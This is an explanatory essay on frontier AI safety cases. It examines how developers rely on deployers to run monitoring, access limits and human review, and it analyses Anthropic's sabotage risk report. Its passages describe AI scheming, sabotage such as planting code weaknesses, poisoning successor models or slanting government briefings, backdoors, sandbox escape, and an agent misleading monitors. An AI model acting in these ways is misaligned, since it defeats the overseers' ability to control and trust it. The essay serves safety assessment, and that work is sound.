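# Safety cases that assume a careful deployer

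## Safety cases, developers and deployers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, and since 2024 researchers have been adapting the method to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model, normally writes the case. What happens to the model after release depends largely on the deployer, the organisation or person who puts it to work and decides its permissions, oversight and purpose. A developer who argues that a model is safe in use must therefore make assumptions about deployers, and often assumes they will be careful.

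### The parts of a safety case

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety case for an imaginary model open to anyone with a free online account. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk in that setting. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

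Nobody can test such a claim directly, so the developer breaks it into sub-claims small enough to test. In the sketch, each sub-claim is that the model lacks a particular dangerous capability. The developer supports the sub-claims with evaluation results, expert consultations, and reports from outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The developer also has to explain why the top claim follows if the sub-claims are true. Engineers often draw the whole argument as a chart in Goal Structuring Notation, with lines running from the top claim down to the evidence.

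A safety case also describes its context, which includes what the model is, who can access it and which safeguards surround it. In the sketch, an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. The case also states its assumptions, the conditions under which it holds. Buhl and colleagues' imaginary developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and "scaffolding" (software wrapped around a model so that it can do more), and for some further training. Once actual improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Assumptions are easy to write down and easy to lose sight of. If one of them fails, the conclusion no longer follows, even if all the evidence is sound.

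A safety case, unlike a checklist, requires the developer to argue that the system is safe enough, not just that the company followed every testing procedure. The reader starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. How safe is safe enough remains open. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the period of deployment as an example of a threshold. If that period is a year, this threshold allows ten thousand times the risk allowed in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, for harm of broadly similar size. Both figures are illustrations, and they give developers little help in deciding what to aim for.

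### From reactors to language models

Safety cases are a British method that grew out of accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, after which the nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. Regulators would set goals and operators, who knew their own plant best, would show how they met them, because fixed rules risked lagging behind a fast-changing industry. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. High-rise housing came last, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The armed forces also adopted the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

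Safety cases have also gone wrong. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, and the review that followed warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries have adopted the method because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

Clymer and colleagues applied safety cases to catastrophic AI risk in March 2024, and Buhl and colleagues followed that October. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, adopted safety cases as a research agenda the same year. Its researchers have since published outline cases, including one for the claim that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their company-wide policies for managing severe risks.

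### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four kinds, which differ in how much they rely on deployment-time controls, the safeguards that work while a model is in use. They explain the four kinds with an analogy in which the AI system is a robber and the catastrophe is the theft of a diamond.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and run it without restrictions. To support this, a red team lists the ways in which the model or its users might cause a catastrophe, then designs safer proxy tasks that anyone able to cause one in those ways could also perform. The developer trains the model specifically on these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompting misses. If the model still fails by a wide margin, the claim stands. The argument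 does not rely on deployment-time controls, so a careless deployer does not weaken it. However, it stops working once models become capable enough to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities in question.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might cause the harm if left free, but claims that the restrictions around it prevent this. The red team plays the part of the model and its users, and tries as hard as it can to get past those restrictions. The argument depends entirely on controls that operate during deployment. Clymer and colleagues define it in terms of measures "put in place by the developer", and they require the developer to keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) secure, because a thief could run the model without the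 controls. They consider deployers at an earlier step, where the developer must justify its assumptions about the setting. One of their examples is the assumption that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service.

A trustworthiness argument claims that a model could cause harm but reliably won't. The version Clymer and colleagues describe still relies on monitoring and access limits, though less heavily than a control argument does, because a failure too rare to appear in testing may still appear among millions of uses. Several models check one another, so that a single failure does no great harm, and the developer counts failures as they occur and widens access in stages.

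The last kind of argument is deference, in which a credible AI adviser vouches for the safety of other systems. The developer must first show that the adviser is competent and honest, usually with a trustworthiness argument, so deference inherits any reliance on controls in that argument. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues judged existing systems far from credible enough to serve as advisers.

They expect developers to move through the four kinds of argument in this order as models grow stronger. If they are right, the only kind that needs no controls during deployment will be the first to stop working.

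### Who does what after release

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to settle small claims. A developer has trained the model behind the agent. The insurer may buy access from the developer or from a cloud reseller, which offers other firms' models on its own computing platform. The insurer is the deployer, and the clerk who gives the agent its daily work is the user. An outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, examines the developer's safety argument and may also test the model.

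Developer, deployer and user are roles, and one party can hold several. Someone who pays for an AI model at home and connects it to a personal email account is both deployer and user. When a developer's engineers use their own model to write code, the developer is also the deployer. Buhl and colleagues use the word "developer" only for organisations that design and train complete systems, which leaves out the many firms that build products on top of those systems.

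The insurer has three main controls to hand:

- Monitoring: software reads the log of the agent's actions and raises an alert when the agent opens a file unrelated to the claim.
- Access limits: the agent can read claim files but has no login for the payroll system.
- Human review: a clerk approves each payment before any money leaves.

Developers also run their own controls. A plan from October 2024, still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describes filters that scan requests and answers in real time, followed by a slower check in which a cheap model passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Under the plan, Anthropic vets customers who need looser safeguards, and human reviewers handle cases that call for judgement. Anthropic designed these layers chiefly to stop people seeking help with weapons. Such a filter may well catch a request for help making a nerve agent, but it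 cannot detect that the insurer's agent has just paid a claim the policy does not cover.

### Safety cases and risk reports in late 2026

Published safety cases for released models are still rare. The closest equivalent is the risk report, a developer's published assessment of the risk its models pose, and the main example comes from Anthropic. The company piloted the format on its summer 2025 models, and METR reviewed the pilot report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic made regular reports part of its policy in February 2026. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

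The section on misalignment (models acting on goals that nobody intended) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the basic structure of a safety case, with eight numbered claims, several of which have sub-claims. Its arguments resemble three of the four kinds that Clymer and colleagues describe. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities (close to inability), that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely (trustworthiness), and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from lesser forms of misalignment (control). One sub-claim deals with use outside the company.

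The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, rather than for each release. It also requires a separate analysis of any publicly released model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to develop or deploy. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when its case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

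A Risk Report's conclusion also differs from that of a classic safety case. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Under its current policy, it states the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. A Risk Report can therefore describe a significant risk even when Anthropic decides to proceed.

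Anthropic must get outside review when a heavily redacted report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, or when the trust asks for it. It has sought more review than that, on varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, the evaluators also had extensive non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers learned of this disagreement from the review, but the reviewers had no power to act on it.

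Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which a developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator then rules on it. At Anthropic, the company's own executives make that decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Analysts at the research centre GovAI are more positive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They value the reports for their transparency and hope other companies will copy them, but note that they rest largely on self-reporting. Anthropic does not really dispute this, and in its policy names third-party governance of all the leading developers as probably the best way to judge whether such arguments are adequate.

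### The safety engineers' objection

Some of the sharpest criticism of AI safety cases comes from the field that AI researchers borrowed the idea from. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that AI safety cases leave out much of the original practice. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI researchers tend to write theirs for release, and to argue, in effect, that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. The York researchers point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made a long series of decisions that reduced the chance of failure, and that testing it by firing birds at it is one step among many.

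Feakins and colleagues also object to the lack of hazard analysis in AI safety cases. In a hazard analysis, a safety engineer lists what could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, removes or reduces what they can, and records who accepts the remaining risk. AI safety cases mostly start instead from a short list of catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a familiar fault, such as a badly specified goal, then becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. They also criticize points of method, such as Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that independent experts write a "risk case" to set against each safety case, an idea that the UK Ministry of Defence had already examined and rejected.

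Parts of this have dated, or were too strong to begin with. Clymer and colleagues did ask for auditors who would go on checking a case after release and withdraw approval if it failed, and a company that reissues its assessment every few months is not treating safety as settled on launch day. Nor is established practice as secure a standard as the critics imply, given what Habli and colleagues concede about the evidence for it. (Habli is an author of both papers.)

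The complaint about setting is harder to answer. Habli and colleagues observe that AI safety cases examine what a model can do in isolation from any particular place of use. Buhl and colleagues would reply that a general-purpose model has no particular place of use, since many people will use it for open-ended work. That is true, but it makes the hazards hard to assess, because they depend on the setting. For the insurer's agent, they depend on which files it can open, which payments it can make and whether the clerk reads each payment before approving it. Habli and colleagues propose to nest the argument about the model inside a second argument about the whole system around it, including its monitoring and human oversight. A developer can write the inner argument, but the deployer has most of the facts needed for the outer one.

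## What it means to rely on a careful deployer

A developer that doesn't know what the deployer knows can still reach a conclusion about safety in use by assuming that deployers will run the controls on which that conclusion depends. This careful-deployer assumption may be stated or unstated. A developer that hopes customers will monitor its agent relies on them only when it takes credit for the monitoring, which means counting the monitoring's expected effect when it estimates the remaining risk.

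### The deletion test

A safety case assumes a careful deployer if its top claim no longer follows once every deployer-run control is removed. A deployer-run control is one that works only if the deployer sets it up and keeps it running. For the insurer's claims agent, these controls are the clerk's approval of payments, the alerts about unrelated files and the block on the payroll system. If the developer can still show without them that the risk is below its threshold, the case doesn't assume a careful deployer, however much advice to deployers it contains. Otherwise, the developer needs evidence about deployers.

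Safety engineers would call this test a search for a defeater, which *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) defines as anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. Anyone who has the safety case can run the test without knowing how deployers behave. A case that fails may still be sound, because the developer may have good reason to think that deployers run the controls.

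The test can also show that an argument is not the kind its developer said it was. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). The company reasoned that a scheming model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. But a model needs stealth only if somebody is watching it, so without oversight only the claim about awareness remains. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and four others, found that the sources cited for that claim establish less than the argument needs.

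A few months later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that Google DeepMind's inability case was in fact a control case. They pointed out that a customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight with it.

### Conditions of use, scope and the developer's own controls

A condition of use is a requirement the deployer must meet for the safety case to apply, and the careful-deployer assumption is a prediction that deployers will meet it. Suppose a developer claims that its agent is safe wherever staff review each change before it goes live. That claim could be true even if no customer reviewed anything. But if the developer uses the claim to justify selling the agent to everyone, it is assuming that customers will review the changes. Railway engineers attach "safety application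 conditions" to components, listing the assumptions behind the claim about the component and the obligations of whoever builds it into a larger system. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same.

When a developer restricts the scope of a safety case, it leaves some settings out of the claim. Google DeepMind's case covered only "internal deployment", so it made no claim about customers, careful or careless. This becomes a problem when someone outside the company relies on the conclusion.

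In a twelve-week exercise, Barrett and colleagues played the staff of RobotCorp, an invented maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its product code, and the team examined whether the company could build its own safety case on Google DeepMind's. The original case relied on Google's own oversight and had unresolved defeaters. Its threshold for severe harm, which the team took to be above $1 billion, was also far higher than RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. The team had to design new controls for RobotCorp but lacked the evidence to show that they were adequate. It eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence.

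A restriction of scope also has to match what the developer sells. If a developer excludes hospitals from its safety case but keeps selling to them, it has no safety case for their use.

The deletion test leaves developer-run controls in place. Filters on the developer's own servers work whether or not the insurer has thought about safety, and the developer can measure their performance from its logs. Other controls depend on both the developer and the deployer. For example, a coding agent may come with a monitor that is on by default but can be turned off by customers. The developer built the monitor, but the deployer decides whether it keeps running, so it should be deleted in the test. The developer can then add it back to the safety case with evidence of how many customers leave it on.

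### Stated, unsupported and unstated assumptions

Clymer and colleagues ask developers to justify their assumptions about the setting, meaning any claims whose truth does not depend on how the AI systems behave. One of their examples concerns the terms of service, but the one they work through is the claim that outsiders will not steal the model's weights without meaningful help from AI. They suggest that outside auditors could check this claim by attacking the developer's security. Auditors can do that at one company but hardly at every customer, and Clymer and colleagues offer no comparable way to check whether customers follow the terms.

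Their framework also makes it seem easier to vouch for the reviewers than it often is. They count the people who review flagged outputs as part of the system under assessment, and give the example of contractors OpenAI employs to do this. But when the deployer employs the reviewers instead, the developer does not train them and may not know whether they exist.

A developer can handle the careful-deployer assumption in three ways. It can state the assumption and give evidence for it, such as usage logs showing how many customers keep the monitor on, or proof that the agent stops working when the monitor is off. It can state the assumption without evidence. Or it can leave the assumption out, in which case readers have to work out that the conclusion depends on it.

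One premise in Google DeepMind's case, which belongs in the middle group, is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the external reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples, only a short paragraph observing that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. They also found counterexamples in which ordinary oversight failed without anyone hiding anything. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.

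Some companies acknowledge that safety cases need many assumptions but do not spell them out. For this reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50 per cent for setting out its essential assumptions. An unstated assumption may go undisputed because nobody notices it, including the developer's own staff.

Developers can fairly reply that any claim about safety in use depends partly on the users. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) observe in *Modelling software design diversity* that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that this reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. A developer cannot station its own clerk at an insurer that deploys its system, and the insurer knows more about insurance claims than the developer does. Relying on deployers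 is often sensible, but the developer should still say how much it relies on them and why it thinks it can.

### Four hard cases

When Google's engineers use Gemini to write Google's code, Google is both developer and deployer, so every control is in a sense deployer-run. Yet the people who write the safety case may never have met the people who review the code. The external reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. They also could not tell what oversight applied to which teams. The test should therefore treat the teams using the model as the deployer and delete the controls they have to run. The safety case still assumes that these teams are careful, but the company can check that against its own records, so it has less excuse for leaving the assumption untested.

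A firm that buys through a cloud reseller has a third party between itself and the developer. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives the terms on which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, resells two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS keeps all inputs and outputs for up to 30 days and scans them automatically for abuse, and its staff may review whatever the scan flags. AWS does not share this material with Anthropic. When Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, AWS had customers switch on a setting that allowed such sharing, but it now lists that setting as a legacy option.

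AWS's checks survive the deletion test because the buyer does not run them. But Anthropic does not run them either, and it cannot confirm from its own logs that AWS carries them out well. The safety case therefore makes a separate assumption that AWS is diligent, which needs its own evidence. The checks' coverage is also incomplete, because AWS retains no data from customers in one programme until the end of 2026. And because the checks are designed to catch abuse, they would do little about an honest mistake by the insurer's agent.

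An outside evaluator who receives a model with its safeguards lowered temporarily becomes the deployer. The evaluator decides which tools and networks the model can reach, and has to contain it. Because the developer has deliberately weakened its own controls, it cannot use a safety case that assumes they are at full strength. The evaluation needs its own safety case, probably one that relies on a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Relying on a sandbox also assumes a careful deployer, and that assumption is not trivial, since Barrett and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI incident as evidence that AI systems may break out of sandboxes. The same problem can arise between two products. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with additional safeguards on Fable, particularly for cyber security and biology. A safety case that depends on those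 additional safeguards does not apply to Mythos.

At the other extreme is the hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models, the smaller of which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI warns that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products, so any claim that the models are as well protected as those products would fail the deletion test.

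For severe risks, OpenAI nearly ran the test itself. To imitate a determined attacker, its staff retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk and for cyber risk. This claim does not rely on a deployer. A document can therefore pass the test on one claim and fail it on another, so readers should apply it to each claim separately.

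### An illustrative coding agent

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A developer sells a coding agent to many software companies. The agent writes code, runs commands and can change live systems. The developer argues as follows:

1. Without controls, the agent would cause about 100 serious incidents a year across all customers, such as the deletion of a live database.
2. In tests, a monitoring program supplied with the agent stops 95 per cent of harmful actions.
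3. The agent will therefore cause about 5 serious incidents a year, which is below the developer's limit of 10.

Customers have to install the monitor themselves and assign someone to answer its alerts. The developer does not mention this, so the assumption is unstated. Once the monitor is deleted, the estimate goes back to 100 and the top claim fails. The developer could add that customers will install the monitor because the manual tells them to, but that would be an assertion without evidence. Suppose it goes further, checks, and finds that the monitor operates in 60 per cent of use, weighted by danger. The assumption now has evidence attached, and the evidence defeats the case:

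Remaining harm = h(1 − c·d)

Here h is the harm without controls, c is coverage, and d is the detection rate. Coverage is the share of use in which the control operates, weighted by how dangerous that use is. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the control stops where it operates. With h = 100 and d = 0.95, full coverage leaves 5 incidents a year. Coverage of 60 per cent leaves 43, more than eight times the developer's estimate.

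The developer's engineers might respond by improving the monitor, since that is the part they control. If they raise its detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent, 40.6 incidents remain.

| Coverage | d = 0.95 | d = 0.99 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 24 | 20.8 | 20 |
| 60% | 43 | 40.6 | 40 |

The reason is that most of the remaining harm comes from uncovered use, which accounts for h(1 − c), or 40 incidents. The monitor's misses account for hc(1 − d), or 3, and a better monitor can reduce only those. Even a perfect monitor at 60 per cent coverage would leave 40 incidents, more than the 38.25 the existing monitor would leave at 65 per cent. Uncovered use remains the larger source of harm until coverage passes 1/(2 − d), which is about 95 per cent for this monitor.

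The formula is simple and can make the developer's safety case look stronger than it is. Detection helps only if it comes in time, and an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, which is one of the objections Barrett and colleagues left unresolved at RobotCorp. The value of h may also rise if customers give the agent more freedom because they trust the monitor. The developer has to measure c among real deployers, and just counting monitored sessions is not enough.

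Road safety researchers met a similar problem with seat belts. *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use* (Evans, 1987) used a finding that drivers who did not wear belts crashed 53 per cent more often than drivers who did. According to *Reconsidering the Effects of Seat Belt Laws and Their Enforcement Status*, seat belt laws raised belt use least among the people most likely to crash, such as the young and people who drink alcohol.

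If the coding agent's monitor runs in 60 per cent of sessions, and the other sessions are 53 per cent more dangerous, the monitor's weighted coverage is 60/(60 + 40 × 1.53), or just under 50 per cent. That leaves 53 incidents instead of 43. For seat belts, Evans found that allowing for such differences never changed the expected reduction in deaths by more than 5.3 per cent. The correction could be much larger for AI agents, because an agent with access to a live database can do many times the damage of one confined to a test copy.

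Poor coverage also slows the developer's response. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one of them attempting a catastrophe. If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance k of being caught, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is s/(s + k). Suppose the developer uses the same monitor, and one in ten of the attempts it does not stop succeeds. The chance then rises from about 0.5 per cent with full coverage to 7 per cent with 60 per cent coverage, because the systems can try again after an attempt that nobody notices. Even these figures are optimistic, because an AI may learn about the controls from unnoticed attempts, as Clymer and colleagues warn, and a deployer who catches an attempt has to tell the developer before the developer can respond.

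### Why layers fail together

Developers usually make up for an imperfect control by adding others. Suppose the developer of the coding agent now relies on customers for monitoring, access limits and human review, and each is missing in 20 per cent of deployments. If the gaps are independent, all three are missing in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of deployments, but if the same careless deployers lack all three, the figure is 20 per cent. If the danger is spread evenly across deployments, those unprotected deployments alone would cause 20 serious incidents a year, twice the developer's limit.

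Reality may lie somewhere between the two. If a quarter of deployers are careless and have a 65 per cent chance of lacking any given control, while the rest are careful and have a 5 per cent chance, each control is still missing in 20 per cent of deployments overall. But all three are missing in 6.9 per cent, nearly nine times the figure for independent gaps, and careless deployers account for almost all of those cases.

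Software engineers worked out the mathematics behind this in the 1980s, when they hoped that independently written versions of a program would rarely fail at once. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with the first major breakthrough in modelling the problem. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so different versions tend to fail on the same ones, and the more the difficulty varies, the more often they fail together. The same reasoning applies to deployers, with carelessness in place of difficulty. Let q be a deployer's probability of lacking any given control. Across all deployers, the chance that two controls are both missing is the square of the average q plus the variance of q. This equals the chance for independent gaps only if every deployer is equally careful.

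Experiments support the theory, at least for software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson, who compared programs that different people had written to the same specification. They found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper also reports a newer experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent.

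These experiments concern existing programs that fail, but a careless deployer may have no controls in place. Cost is the most likely reason for several controls to be missing at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the term "safety tax" for what is given up to make a system safe, including any loss of performance, and lists unwillingness to accept it among the causes that could defeat several safety techniques at once. The paper is mostly about how developers train models, but a small firm in a hurry has the same reason to skip the monitor, the access limits and the review. Some deployers may instead treat the controls as substitutes, and drop human review because their access limits are strict. If enough of them do so, fewer than 0.8 per cent would lack all three. To find out, a developer would have to record which controls each deployer uses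 together, because separate averages for each control don't show how often all three are missing.

Deployers who run every control may still get less protection than they expect, because the controls can fail together. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times, but if they are perfectly correlated, the extra nine add nothing. For example, a monitor and a human reviewer might both miss a harmful change because the agent described it misleadingly. Barrett and colleagues encountered this problem in their RobotCorp exercise. Their argument depended on four properties of the company's safeguards being jointly sufficient, which required that no single fault could defeat all four. They rated the objection that one fault could do so as high in severity and left it open.

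## What published safety arguments say about outside use

Anthropic appears to have published more than any other developer about what might go wrong when outside organisations use its models. Its reports are therefore the easiest to criticise, but a company that doesn't state its assumptions may rely on deployers just as heavily.

### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model that February. Company policy then required a written case about misalignment only for models that had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but was finding such judgements harder to make with confidence. When it launched its previous model, it had promised to write a sabotage report for every clearly stronger model, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

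Anthropic defines sabotage as a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions, on its own initiative, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Its assessment does not cover people who deliberately use the model to do harm. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic says the likelihood of sabotage depends partly on oversight. It would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were always heavily involved in reviewing what they did. It would consider it highly plausible if organisations routinely gave models the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Anthropic knows roughly where its own use of models falls between these two cases, but says it knows less about how other organisations use them.

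Anthropic then describes eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. Six involve Anthropic itself. For example, the model might plant weaknesses in the company's code or poison the training data of its successors. The other two involve rival AI developers and major governments. For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often and how skilfully the model would have to misbehave, and rates the factors that reduce the risk as strong, moderate or weak.

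It concentrates on its own use because its models are likely to get powerful access there first, and because sabotage there could most affect the course of AI development. It believes governments account for a large majority of the risk that doesn't come from AI developers. It pays little attention to ordinary businesses, such as the insurer with its claims agent. This is a reasonable way to rank catastrophes, but the insurer can learn very little from it about whether its own agent is safe.

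Inside the company, Anthropic uses an automated monitor that samples coding sessions, requires human review of code entering shared codebases, runs some agents in sandboxes and has controls on network traffic. It says it does not monitor outside use for sabotage. It relies on people to report strange behaviour voluntarily, by clicking a thumbs-down button, sending an email or complaining on social media.

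### Sabotage at another AI developer

The first of the two outside pathways concerns Claude's use in important research roles at other organisations that could train a frontier model. Anthropic gives three reasons why it thinks the risk is low.

It rates the model's lack of any consistent tendency towards sabotage as a moderate mitigation. Most of the evidence comes from general testing of the model, and only "a few very lightweight assessments" address whether it would behave differently in another developer's service. In those tests, Anthropic's models tended to have a more positive view of Anthropic than of its rivals, but the difference was not large enough for the company to expect sabotage.

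Anthropic also gives a moderate rating to monitoring and related safeguards. It concedes that it can monitor third parties far less than it monitors itself, but thinks the people operating the model would have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards catastrophe, because the model might reveal what it was doing in its visible reasoning or do something clumsy or inexplicable.

Anthropic's terms of service are a weak mitigation. They forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing frontier models, and Anthropic thinks this probably prevents at least large, long-running projects of that kind. It acknowledges that privacy limits its ability to enforce the rule.

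The argument about operators rests almost entirely on the assumption that they are careful. Anthropic counts operators' vigilance as a safeguard but offers no data on whether they are vigilant. It has some grounds for optimism, because staff at a rival laboratory understand language models and have good reason to be suspicious of a competitor's product. But Anthropic's own staff also understand language models, and most of them approve code changes automatically, according to the same report.

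Customers may also have less reasoning to read than the argument suggests. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has summarised its models' thinking by default since Claude Opus 4, to make it harder for competitors to train models on it. A summary might still reveal a blatant plan but is less likely to reveal a subtle one. Anthropic does not explain how much the summaries reduce an operator's chance of noticing such plans.

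Anthropic gives only a weak rating to its own monitoring against a rogue copy of the model running inside the company, although it operates those monitors and has tested some of them. It gives a moderate rating to other developers' vigilance, which has not been measured. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, since a single successful rogue copy could do serious damage, whereas Anthropic may think that sabotaging a rival's research would take longer. Still, a reader might have expected other developers' vigilance to get the lower rating because it is untested.

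### Sabotage inside a government

The government pathway involves what Anthropic calls decision sabotage. A model that helps determine which information and ideas reach important officials might use that position to steer what the government does. It would have to do this across many conversations with decision-makers and their advisers without making its influence obvious. Anthropic therefore rates the required misbehaviour as high in frequency and moderate in complexity.

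Anthropic's main argument is that a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances cannot slant hundreds of briefings in the same direction. To do that, the model would need consistent goals, and Anthropic has found no sign of any. It rates this as a strong mitigation and finds it "largely sufficient to rule out risk", except for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an adversary has trained into the model. Anthropic has seen no successful attack of this kind, but it knows little about how governments use Claude, so it cannot easily build realistic tests to look for one.

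Anthropic describes monitoring here in almost the same words it used for other developers, including the fairly good chance that operators will notice, but this time it rates the mitigation as weak. It doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps it is because a minister who receives a slanted briefing has nothing obvious to compare it with, whereas an engineer can rerun an experiment that looks wrong.

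The remaining mitigation, rated moderate, is that governments will probably use Claude in more limited ways than Anthropic does. Anthropic observes that governments, especially legislatures, are generally conservative about new technology, and that AI models do not have a public reputation for high reliability.

A government's doubts about a model's reliability can limit the model's access, but nobody has committed to maintaining that limit. The government will probably relax its restrictions as its doubts fade, and AI companies are working hard to reduce those doubts. A single enthusiastic department could also give a model a great deal of influence while the legislature is still debating whether to allow it on office computers.

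Under the deletion test from the previous section, the government pathway keeps more of its support than the developer pathway. Without the operators' vigilance, the case about rival developers rests on one moderate mitigation and one weak one, and the weak one depends on customers obeying the terms of service. The case about governments still has its strong mitigation after both vigilance and official caution are removed. Anthropic says that its safeguards matter in most of the pathways and that changing them substantially could raise the risk substantially. It does not say how much its overall conclusion depends on the safeguards at other AI developers, and this is hard to work out from ratings given in words.

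### The claims that carry the weight

Near the end of the report is a table of thirteen "load-bearing" claims, each with an event that would call it into question. This is unusually helpful, because it tells readers in advance what would count against Anthropic. Five of the thirteen give a fair idea of the rest:

| Claim | Event that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| New models lack abilities that would defeat the safeguards | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage |
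| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the last one, or an equivalent jump in pretraining |
| Many forms of monitoring give visibility | A pathway clearly applies, but fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility into a new model's behaviour |
| People take part in critical safety and security research | Models do nearly all the important work in one area, and no expert routinely reviews it in depth |
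| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Anthropic gains credible evidence that a major government using Claude relies on any language model in this way |

The claim about 25 technical staff was probably written with Anthropic's own offices in mind. Read literally, it also covers governments, since decision sabotage is one of the pathways. On that reading, a single ministry would undermine the argument if it gave a new model an influential role overseen by only a dozen engineers.

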